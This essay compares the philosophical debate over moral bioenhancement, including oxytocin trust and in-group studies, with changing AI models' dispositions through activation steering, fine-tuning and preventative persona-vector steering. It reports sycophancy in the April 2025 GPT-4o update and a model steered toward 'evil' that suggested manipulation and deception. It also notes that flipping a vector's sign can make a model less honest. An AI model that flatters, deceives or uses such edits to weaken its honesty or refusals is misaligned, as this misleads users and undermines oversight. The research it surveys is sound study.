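# Lessons from the moral bioenhancement debate for directly editing AI dispositions

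## The moral bioenhancement debate and the comparison with AI

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs or other biomedical means to improve a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct. The usual examples are drugs that would reduce aggression, weaken unconscious racial bias or strengthen empathy, though philosophers also discuss brain stimulation and genetic selection. In their Routledge Encyclopaedia of Philosophy entry *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas sort such interventions by target, metric and means. The target is the feature to be changed, such as a tendency to violence. The metric is the kind of improvement sought, such as fewer impermissible acts. The means is the method used, such as a pill or a course of counselling, and it alone determines whether an enhancement is biomedical.

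The current debate dates from 2008, when the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published two papers in one special issue. Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that people could permissibly improve their own motives with drugs. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity urgently needed to find out how to do this. Both papers were about humans, but engineers can now change the dispositions of AI models by acting on the models' internal workings, which raises the question of whether the objections to moral bioenhancement also apply to these changes. Very little published work makes that comparison. Conclusions about AI that come from published authors are attributed by name, and the rest are inferences from the two literatures.

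### Douglas's argument

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) argued against what he called the Bioconservative Thesis, which holds that even if biomedical enhancement were technically possible and legal, it would be morally impermissible for people to engage in it. He limited the thesis to roughly the next hundred years and to techniques that might plausibly exist by then. Its defenders often argue that enhancement harms others. For example, someone who takes a drug to become cleverer may beat unenhanced people to jobs. Douglas built his case on the point that this objection loses most of its force if the drug makes its user treat other people better.

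1. Some emotions are bad motives in themselves, or interfere with good ones.
2. Weakening such an emotion would, for some people in some circumstances, leave them with better motives overall.
3. Biomedical means of doing this will probably exist within the period in question.
4. A person who could use them safely and freely would have a moral reason to do so, and no good reason against it.
5. Such a person could therefore permissibly enhance himself, and the Bioconservative Thesis is false.

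The thesis covers every case, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. In choosing his, Douglas avoided saying which motives are good, because philosophers disagree about whether sympathy or correct reasoning makes a motive good, and a judge needs different motives from a parent. He looked instead for "counter-moral emotions" that obstruct all the candidates. One example is strong aversion to a racial group, which is a bad motive, biases a person who is weighing other people's claims, and limits sympathy. His other example is impulsive violent aggression, although he grants that aggression may be exactly the right response when one person attacks another in the street.

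His definition of moral enhancement is lenient in two ways. It compares the whole set of a person's future motives with and without the change, so a change can count as an enhancement even if one motive is worse. It also depends only on what one could reasonably expect beforehand, so a change that turns out badly can still have been an enhancement.

The scientific premise was the least secure. Douglas cited twin and adoption studies of aggression, and evidence linking it to a variant of the gene for the enzyme monoamine oxidase A and to disturbances in the brain's serotonin system. He also cited brain-imaging studies linking racial aversion to the amygdala, which helps regulate emotion. None of this evidence showed that a drug could improve anyone's motives, and Douglas inferred only that interventions on fairly simple emotional drives might arrive in the medium term.

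To support the moral premise, Douglas imagined a man, Smith, who has some bad motives and can take a pill that weakens the emotions behind them. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas compares him with Jones, who could reach the same result by reflection and effort. Jones plainly has a reason to improve herself, and whatever explains that reason, such as the good consequences or her concern for others, is also present in Smith's case.

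Douglas then considers reasons Smith might refuse. The philosopher Michael Sandel holds that enhancement expresses an unwillingness to accept what one has been given; Douglas replies that a person should not accept bad motives. Others object that the pill is unnatural. Douglas borrows three senses of the word from David Hume: supernatural, unusual and artificial. He argues that the pill is not supernatural, and that being unusual or artificial is no reason to avoid it. He also answers worries about loss of identity and freedom.

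Douglas concedes that better motives can backfire. Two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catch, and Jim cares only about his own payoff. If Jim knows that Jack will cheat, he does better by keeping to the quota (a payoff of 5 rather than 1). If he knows that Jack will keep his word, he does better by overfishing (11 rather than 10), so Jack's honesty gives Jim a reason to cheat. With slightly different payoffs the effect reverses, and Douglas concludes that a net increase in free-riding is unlikely. His two invented games are weak support for that conclusion because they cannot show which kind of situation is more common.

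Douglas leaves open whether anyone may develop these drugs or permit their use, because the same technology might be used to make people more selfish. He also stipulates that the pill is safe and freely chosen. An engineer who edits a model can assume neither, because the model does not choose the edit and its side effects have to be tested by experiment. Douglas's argument therefore does not establish that editing a model's dispositions is permissible, but it does give a reason to doubt that changing motives directly is wrong simply because it is direct.

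### The argument from catastrophic harm

The first premise of Persson and Savulescu's argument about danger is that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any given day, but they could save as many people only in the rare event that those people were in danger and the drivers were able to help. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), their reply to the bioethicist John Harris, Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls when one card goes and stands only while all or most of them stay in place.

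Technology increases both powers, but the power to harm remains greater. Nuclear weapons made it possible to cause what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, which is making worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever. Other weapons require fewer resources. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) describes how Australian scientists accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and how the study then appeared on the internet. A small group might apply such knowledge to smallpox. As more people acquire such power, a few who are malevolent or deranged can endanger everyone.

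The argument also covers slower harms that nobody has to intend, such as climate change. Human moral psychology evolved in small societies with simple tools, and people still care most about those close to them and about the near future. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) argue that moral education has not kept pace with technology, and that the gap between what people can do and what they are morally capable of doing is widening. They compare the modest moral improvement of the past 2,500 years with the technological progress of the same period. They hold that the central moral dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice, have a biological basis. They therefore think that drugs or genetic changes could in principle strengthen these dispositions, and that people ought to look for ways to do it.

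Their evidence for the biological basis includes similarities between identical twins and average differences in empathy between women and men. That isn't enough for their argument, because a trait can have biological causes even if no drug can improve it without changing the rest of the mind. They partly allow for this by calling their proposal "cautious". They accept that the research may find nothing safe and effective, that people may misuse what it finds, and that education and legal reform remain necessary. But in 2008 they had also argued that safe moral enhancements, if anyone developed them, should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water".

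Critics doubt that moral bioenhancement would reach the people who pose the greatest danger. Harris pointed out that a lone terrorist is unlikely to volunteer for treatment. Forsberg and Douglas summarise the reply that great harms also come from ordinary failings spread across many people, so even partial uptake would reduce some risks. This reply works better for carbon emissions than for engineered smallpox. Gordon and Ragonese raise a different worry in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They argue that holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, to avoid creating cleverer wrongdoers, threatens the development of moral enhancement itself. Persson and Savulescu had already said in 2011 that they did not want such a halt, because finding moral enhancers in time might require faster science.

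Their 2011 paper does list artificial intelligence among the technologies with which people might destroy life on Earth, but they propose changing the dispositions of humans, not of AI.

### The range of objections

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) is a systematic review of the literature. The reviewers searched nine databases for English-language publications that explicitly discussed the topic, and included 85. They coded every argument and grouped the results into six clusters, most of which contain arguments on both sides.

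| Cluster | An argument in favour | An argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Education alone has not overcome the limits of human moral nature | Education has brought real progress, and defective institutions cause many of the evils |
| Agreement on the goal | Reasonable moral views overlap enough to identify some clear improvements | Moral theories conflict, and a virtue in one role or situation is a vice in another |
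| Feasibility | Early research suggests that drugs and brain stimulation can reduce aggression | Moral psychology is too complex for such blunt instruments |
| Means | Results matter more than the method that produced them | Education treats the learner as an equal, while a biomedical intervention treats a person as an object |
| Freedom, identity and autonomy | Sparing the victims of serious crimes outweighs some loss of freedom | A person who cannot do wrong has lost something valuable |
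| Social effects | Other people benefit when someone becomes more moral | The unenhanced may exploit the enhanced, and one moral outlook may crowd out the rest |

Experiments can settle much of the disagreement about feasibility, but not whether freedom to do wrong is worth having. Some objections concern what happens to the person who takes the drug, while others concern who chose the goal and would apply whatever the drug acted on. So no single answer covers the whole debate when the subject is a machine.

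Specker and colleagues also thought that too much of the literature they had read speculated about remote possibilities, such as the genetic engineering of virtue, and that remarkably little dealt with safety. Although their own table lists 25 works that raise unintended effects, several of the examples they discuss are moral effects, such as an increase in empathy that makes a person less fair, and the risks of particular medical procedures hardly come up. Later writing has not brought the sides together. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found "extreme polarization". The debate has since spread to new substances, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* sets out a plan to review the arguments about psychedelic drugs.

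### Direct and indirect intervention

A disposition is a standing tendency to judge, feel or act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Irritability is a disposition, and so is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes. Calling the chatbot's tendency a disposition does not imply that the chatbot feels anything.

A direct intervention, such as a pill that dulls anger, changes a disposition by acting on the brain or the network, without offering reasons for the change. An indirect intervention, such as an argument that the anger is unfair, gives the subject reasons, evidence or experience to assess. Douglas draws a similar distinction in *Enhancing moral conformity and enhancing moral worth*, where direct means are those that work "without engaging our deliberative faculties".

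Other writers use these terms differently. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer calls an enhancement direct if it aims at particular ideas, motives or behaviours, and indirect if it aims at more reliable moral thinking, whatever conclusions people then reach. A lecture against racism would be direct for Schaefer but indirect by the definition above, and a drug that improved reasoning in general would be the reverse.

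Scholars disagree about whether the difference matters morally. Neil Levy defends a "parity principle", which holds that only the effect on the agent matters, not the means. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and give them less control over the result. Many people seem uneasy about such changes to their own character. Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, cites a survey that offered nineteen traits for biomedical enhancement, in which respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

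Two techniques for changing AI models can be compared with the pill. Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers, the steering vector, to a model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The model's stored parameters, or weights, don't change, so the effect lasts only while the vector is being added. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, and the new dispositions persist until someone changes the weights again.

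Researchers already use both steering and fine-tuning on models' moral traits. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (2024) pushed a model's answers towards Kantian reasoning, on which only duties matter, or towards utilitarian reasoning, on which only consequences do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) steered models with vectors based on moral foundations theory, a psychological account that divides moral concern into a few basic kinds. *CounterMoral* (2026) used full fine-tuning and a variant that needs less compute as baselines for three other methods of altering a model's moral judgements. Other work, including *Rage against the authority machines*, instead examines how AI advisers might improve their users' morals.

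### When an objection carries over

An objection to moral bioenhancement carries over to AI only if every premise it needs is also true of the AI case. One can test this by listing the premises, replacing the person with the model and the drug with the edit, and checking whether each premise is still true. The test has four possible verdicts.

- The objection holds unchanged, because all its premises are true of the model as they stand.
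- It holds in altered form, because one premise is false of models but a close substitute is true and supports a similar conclusion.
- It holds only if the AI is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake.
- It fails, because a premise is false of models and nothing similar can replace it.

This way of arguing has a precedent in the bioenhancement debate. Mark Walker, who proposed selecting embryos for genes linked to virtue, treated an objection as weak if it would equally condemn moral education. Robert Sparrow replied that moral education, unlike bioenhancement, involves a basic moral equality between teacher and pupil. Comparisons between people and models call for even more suspicion, because the same word may refer to different things. For example, "empathy" refers to a feeling in a person but may describe only a pattern in the text when applied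 to a model.

One objection to moral bioenhancement is that it can injure the body. Deep brain stimulation, which some philosophers have considered as a moral enhancer, requires a surgeon to place electrodes in the brain, and Specker and colleagues list haemorrhage, infection and death among the risks. This objection does not apply to language models, which have no body to injure. The same review gives rates of 0.5 to 25 per cent for psychiatric side effects, such as depression, in patients who receive the treatment for Parkinson's disease. Those figures are relevant to a different objection, that changing one trait may disturb others. That objection does not depend on surgery or a body, but only experiments on edited models can show whether this happens in them.

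## How steering and fine-tuning change a model's dispositions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to adjust the activations, and the final activations determine how likely each possible next token is. Steering changes the activations, which depend on the text so far, while fine-tuning changes the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

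### Activation steering

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect responses in which the model shows a trait, such as flattery, and responses in which it does not.
2. At one chosen layer, average the activations over each set of responses.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector, v.
4. While the model writes a new response, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv.

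The number α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Averaging and subtracting remove most of what the two sets of responses have in common, such as grammar, so v mainly reflects the trait. The method assumes that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defends only a weak version of this assumption, the view that such directions are approximate but common and stable enough for steering to work.

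GPT-2-XL, an early language model, represents each token with 1,600 numbers at each layer, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (2, 1, 0) with the trait and (0, 1, 1) without it. The current activation is (1, 3, 2), and the steering strength is 0.5.

v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

h + αv = (1, 3, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (2, 3, 1.5)

The second number stays at 3 because the two averages are equal there. An activation's position along v is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the matching numbers in v, divided by the length of v, which is √(2² + 0² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24. The position is (2 + 0 − 2)/√5 = 0 before steering and (4 + 0 − 1.5)/√5, or about 1.12, afterwards. The distance moved is always α times the length of v, so a fixed strength moves every activation equally far, however much of the trait it already shows.

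An early version of the method, activation addition, needed only one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations for the word "Hate" from its activations for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent at the best layer. On another model, OPT, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but also made the text less fluent, raising a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

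Later methods average over many responses, so the vector depends less on the wording of any one pair. The effects increase with steering strength, much as a drug's effects increase with dose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model steered with a vector for "evil". At a strength of 0.5, the model gives slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful advice. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Steering is also unreliable on some prompts, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that varying the strength from token to token worked better than keeping it constant.

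Steering can also be conditional. Lambert describes a technique called activation capping, which uses a vector for the difference between how the model normally behaves as an assistant and how it behaves when playing other characters. The software intervenes only when the activation's position along this vector falls below a threshold, and then adds just enough of the vector to bring it back to the threshold. In one test, a simulated user in distress asked a model to be their only companion. The unmodified model agreed, while the capped one warned against isolation. A comparable pill would act only when its user was about to lose his temper.

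### Fine-tuning on examples and by reward

Developers can fine-tune a model by training it on examples of good answers. For each token in an example, the training software calculates how likely the model was to produce that token, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After many thousands of adjustments, the model tends to write similar answers to questions that weren't in the examples.

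Training by reward lets developers shape a model's behaviour without writing ideal answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and software scores them using a set of reward signals, then changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Lambert notes that training on examples adjusts the model token by token, whereas training by reward judges whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. He adds that training by reward generalises better but costs more, and is harder to control because the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Developers can also train a model on written explanations of why it should behave in a certain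 way, so fine-tuning may not always be a purely direct intervention.

Unlike a fixed steering vector, a change in the weights can affect different activations differently. If a layer multiplies its input h by a table of weights W, fine-tuning replaces W with W + δW, which changes the output by δW × h. Suppose fine-tuning makes the layer add v multiplied by half of the first number in h. For the activation (1, 3, 2), the result is (2, 3, 1.5), the same as with steering. For (4, 3, 2), the fine-tuned layer adds (4, 0, −2) to give (8, 3, 0), while steering still adds (1, 0, −0.5) to give (5, 3, 1.5). Fine-tuning can therefore make a model blunt with experts and gentle with beginners, while a fixed vector pushes it the same way with both.

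More elaborate forms of steering narrow this gap. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out when a change to the activations can reproduce a small change to the weights, then trained steering adjustments that depended on h. On average, these came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy with only 0.04 per cent as many trainable parameters. But steering and fine-tuning could still express different functions, and training both together beat either alone by up to 3.8 per cent. The tests measured only task accuracy, so they don't show that steering can reproduce everything fine-tuning does to a model's character.

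Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour outside the situations in which developers trained it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. The reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy instructions, but during training such mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without them. A later model, GPT-5.5, also had the habit, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to fine-tune that model.

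### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) combines steering with fine-tuning. The researchers automated the extraction of steering vectors, so a user supplies only a trait's name and description. Another language model then writes one set of instructions that encourage the trait and another set that discourage it. The model under study answers questions under both sets, and the difference between its average activations in the two cases is the persona vector. The researchers worked with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

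Anthropic suggested that this could in principle work for any trait. However, the 2026 study *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found traits for which the standard procedure yields no vector, although a vector taken from a related, fine-tuned version of the model can sometimes be used instead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on flawed data to see whether persona vectors could limit the damage. Some of the data had surprisingly broad effects. For example, training on wrong answers to math problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Subtracting the persona vector after training reduced the unwanted traits but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common test of knowledge across many subjects.

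The second remedy, preventative steering, adds the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Fine-tuning changes the weights to bring the model's output closer to the training examples. If the examples are evil, one way to do this is to make the model more evil. If the steering vector has already done that, the weights need to change less in that direction, and removing the vector removes most of the evil. In Anthropic's experiments, this limited the traits with little or no loss in MMLU scores.

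A simplified version of the worked example illustrates this. Suppose the model fits the bad examples best when its activation's position along v is 1.12. An unsteered model starts at 0, so training changes the weights until they add the missing 1.12. If steering adds 1.12 during training, the weights don't need to add anything, and the finished model stays near 0. If steering adds 2.24, it overshoots, and training changes the weights to push the activation back. The finished model ends up below 0, with less of the trait than it had at the start.

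Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found evidence of such an overshoot. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers, training pushed its activations towards evil without steering and away from evil with preventative steering. At strengths that protected the model, steering could make it fit the training examples worse, which wouldn't happen if the vector only supplied the missing evil. Steering also reduced evil in models that already had it. When models trained on the most extreme data were trained further on the same data, those trained with steering scored 61 points lower for evil, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those trained without it. Vaccines rarely cure existing disease, so the comparison with vaccination is imperfect. The change of direction doesn't fully explain the protection, because the method still gave some protection when the researchers removed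 that part of the training signal.

In their measurements, preventative steering reduced the final evil score from 34.3 to 1.3 on moderately evil data, and from 91.7 to 33.3 on the most extreme data, which still leaves a fairly evil model. Stronger steering gave almost complete protection but also kept the model from learning harmless things. Grant and colleagues tested this with evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99.4 per cent in capitals, and steering reduced this to 50.8 per cent even at the moderate strength.

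In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) studied a more ordinary task, teaching a model new facts. Learning new facts might make a model more likely to invent others, because new truths and fabrications are both statements it would not have made before. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, with each fact phrased as 20 questions and answers. Its accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6 per cent to 93 per cent. They then used steering to bring hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the vector after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent and substantially lowered the MMLU score. Preventative steering left accuracy at 79 per cent and preserved the MMLU score. Chen and Arditi call the side effects of preventative steering minor, although the model lost about one in seven of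 the facts it would otherwise have learned.

They also applied preventative steering to medical data that did not encourage any of the three traits, to check whether unnecessary steering was harmful. They found no harm as measured by MMLU, and the steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from already low levels to about zero.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured both refusal and MMLU scores on three models, because MMLU does not test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as they changed the steering strength, but refusal shifted much more. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the 7B Qwen model's rate of compliance with a standard set of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. This is less of a bonus than the figures suggest, because the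 fine-tuning data had probably weakened the model's refusals in the first place. The side effect was also larger than the intended one, as hallucination remained at 77.3 per cent. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and on the Llama model it raised compliance from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. The traits were harder to suppress than in Chen and Arditi's experiments, perhaps partly because Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer.

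*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with several other methods of teaching a model a wanted trait without an unwanted one that appears in the same data. The paper's own method trains a small removable set of weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches it during fine-tuning and then discards it. Across nine tests, versions of this method on average struck a better balance between preserving the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than preventative steering did, though the margins of error were wide. The versions that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly generally preserved less of the wanted one.

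### Drugs, steering and fine-tuning compared

| | Drug | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chemical signalling across the brain, and often in the rest of the body | Activations at one or more chosen layers | Some or all of the weights |
| Duration | Until the body clears the drug, or longer after repeated use | Only while the software adds the vector | Until someone changes or replaces the weights |
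| Reversibility | The person can stop taking it, but may not return to exactly the same state | Complete for new conversations once the software stops adding the vector | Complete if the developer kept the old weights, and difficult otherwise |
| Precision | Low: one drug affects several functions, and people respond differently | Limited: other traits shift too, usually more at greater strength | Limited: a lesson can spread to other traits and situations |
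| Tests on identical copies | Impossible | Possible, with and without the vector | Possible, with the old and new weights |
| Subjects changed at once | One for each dose | Any number of running copies | Every copy that runs on the new weights |

Preventative steering belongs in the last column, because its effects remain in the weights after the vector has gone.

Neither steering nor fine-tuning has a clear advantage over drugs in precision. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* warns that some mental functions need an intermediate level of a drug and worsen at higher doses, and that genes can alter a person's response. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports that single doses of two common drugs changed healthy volunteers' moral choices, but predicts different effects in patients.

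Steering has similar problems. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two models, including prompting (giving the model instructions) and fine-tuning. Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger. No steering method produced more of the intended trait than the better of two prompting methods without also causing more side effects overall. Weak steering sometimes slightly improved other abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, which suggests that the traits were connected inside the model.

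An engineer may at least be able to predict such connections. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so strengthening behaviour A could strengthen B even though strengthening B weakened A. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23 per cent of these effects. But a method developed in the paper predicted, before any steering, which behaviours would change most and in which direction.

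The largest advantage of editing AI is that engineers can test identical copies. A drug trial compares different people, or the same person on different days, and uses averages to separate the drug's effect from other differences. An engineer can give the same thousand questions to a model with and without an edit, vary the edit's strength, and discard the copies that turn out badly before anyone uses them. Edits to AI are also easier to reverse. Ostermann and colleagues describe fine-tuning as hard to reverse, which is true of the weights themselves, but a developer who has kept the old weights can restore them, although this also removes every other improvement in the update.

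These advantages did not prevent a serious mistake at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on the usual tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but this should have given the company little reassurance because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

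OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. No drug could be given to, or withdrawn from, so many people so quickly. Restoring the old weights could not undo the advice users had already received.

Scale also makes an error in a model worse because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same flaw. People who take the same drug differ in their genes, habits and circumstances, so a drug that makes some of them too trusting may leave others unaffected. Doctors also prescribe most drugs to more patients gradually, so they can notice harm in the first ones. A moral enhancer in the water supply, as in Persson and Savulescu's comparison with fluoride, would be more like a model update.

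Douglas's concern about misuse is also more pressing for AI. A chemist who wanted to make people worse would probably need a different drug from the one that improves them, but anyone who can run a model with a steering vector for honesty can make the model less honest by changing the sign of α.

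## Oxytocin and favouritism towards one's own group

Oxytocin is a hormone central to childbirth and breastfeeding. It also carries signals within the brain, and in other mammals it helps mothers bond with their young and mates bond with each other. Advocates of moral bioenhancement hoped that a dose might extend some of this attachment to other people. In 2012 Persson and Savulescu suggested it as a way to increase "pro-social attitudes, like trust, sympathy and generosity", and *Moral Neuroenhancement* (Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, 2017) lists it first among possible methods. Little oxytocin reaches the brain from the bloodstream, so experimenters give it as a nasal spray.

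### The trust game

Much of the early enthusiasm came from one experiment, reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005). The participants were 194 healthy male students in Zurich. Each man sprayed either 24 international units of oxytocin or a placebo into his nose, without knowing which, and made decisions involving real money 50 minutes later.

Most of the men played a trust game in anonymous pairs. Both players start with 12 units of money. The investor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units to the trustee, and the experimenters triple whatever he sends. The trustee then chooses how much to return. If the investor sends all 12, the trustee holds 48, enough for both to finish with 24. But the trustee can also keep everything, so the amount sent measures the investor's trust.

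The 29 investors who took oxytocin sent 17 per cent more on average than the 29 who took the placebo. Thirteen of the oxytocin group sent the maximum amount, compared with six on the placebo. To check whether the drug had simply made the men more willing to take risks, Kosfeld and colleagues ran a second version in which a random mechanism, with the same odds as the real trustees' choices, decided how much came back. In this version, the oxytocin and placebo groups both sent 7.5 units on average.

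This was weaker evidence for a moral enhancer than it first appeared. Trustees who took oxytocin returned no more money than trustees who took the placebo, and Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that the drug does not make people more prosocial in general. It also did not make investors expect more money back. The researchers suggested that it helped investors overcome their fear of betrayal, and warned that selfish people could exploit this. In *Are You Morally Modified?*, Levy, Douglas and colleagues (2014) cite a later study in which oxytocin kept people trusting after repeated betrayals. That benefits only the betrayer, unless being trusted eventually makes him more trustworthy, a possibility they also consider.

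The result was also statistically fragile. The reported probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was 0.029, but that counts only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions doubles it to about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting only one direction was defensible because Kosfeld and colleagues had predicted it, but 58 investors is a small sample for a claim about human trust.

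### Insiders and outsiders

Investors in the Zurich game knew nothing about their partners, so the experiment could not show whether oxytocin's effect depends on who the other person is. To find out, the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues in Amsterdam looked for a parochial effect, meaning increased concern for one's own group that either does not extend to outsiders or comes at their expense.

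*The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010) reports three experiments in which men made choices that affected their own earnings, those of their group and those of a competing group. Oxytocin increased trust and cooperation within the group generally, but it increased aggression towards outsiders only when they threatened the group. De Dreu and colleagues called this defensive aggression, and found no increase in offensive aggression. "Aggression" is a strong word for the behaviour in these games, which Levy and colleagues describe as a refusal to cooperate with outsiders when refusing protected the group.

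A follow-up, *Oxytocin motivates non-cooperation in intergroup conflict to protect vulnerable in-group members* (2012), examined the motive by varying how much a man would lose if the other group refused to cooperate, and how much his fellow members would lose. When he had little to lose but his fellow members had a lot, their vulnerability made him less cooperative towards the other group, but only if he had taken oxytocin. The motive of protecting others, which is usually admirable, led him to act against outsiders' interests.

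The best-known results come from *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), in which De Dreu and colleagues ran five experiments on men. Two used the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. A third measured the extent to which the men attributed distinctively human emotions to their own group and to another group. The last two presented dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. According to Discover's *No love for outsiders*, that person had a Dutch, German or Arab name. Across the five experiments, oxytocin increased favouritism towards insiders and, "to a lesser extent", derogation of outsiders.

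The dilemmas show why the two effects should be separated. Men on the placebo were equally willing to sacrifice an insider and an outsider. Men on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice the insider, but Levy and colleagues point out that they were as willing to sacrifice the outsider as men on the placebo were. The drug produced a bias without making the men more hostile. The bias still harms others, because each time a man spares the insider, the several people the sacrifice would have saved die.

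Researchers soon disputed whether favouring insiders must disadvantage outsiders. Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs, the last of whom had worked on the Zurich trust game, responded with a letter titled "goodwill is not a fixed pie". De Dreu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Chen et al* (2011), stating in the subtitle that goodwill may be unlimited but oxytocin-induced goodwill is not.

People can also favour their own group by lying. Shalvi and De Dreu (2014), in *Oxytocin promotes group-serving dishonesty*, asked people to predict coin tosses and report how well they had done, with higher reported scores earning more for their group. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so if a group's members claim that far more than half of their predictions were correct, some of them must be lying. Participants who took oxytocin lied more for their groups, and did so more quickly, than those who took the placebo.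 They did not expect the other members to lie in return. When only their own earnings were at stake, the drug did not increase lying. The task involved no rival group, so the lies benefited the participants' own group at the expense of whoever paid out the winnings.

Other laboratories have found similar favouritism. In *Effects of Oxytocin on Social Comparisons in Intergroup Situations*, the experimenters assigned people to arbitrary groups and offered them gains and losses alongside another player's. Participants on oxytocin cared more about how they compared with outsiders than with insiders, and sometimes turned down a gain because an outsider would have gained more. Those on the placebo treated insiders and outsiders alike. Oxytocin can also increase people's liking for a nation. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* found no such effect for other cultural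 symbols or for consumer products.

A 2022 review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, concludes that in humans oxytocin increases concern for insiders without changing concern for outsiders. In one of the experiments it describes, Dutch participants who took oxytocin expressed more liking for other Dutch people. On this reading, the hormone does not cause hatred, and "ethnocentrism" overstates its effect.

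### Evidence of more generosity to outsiders

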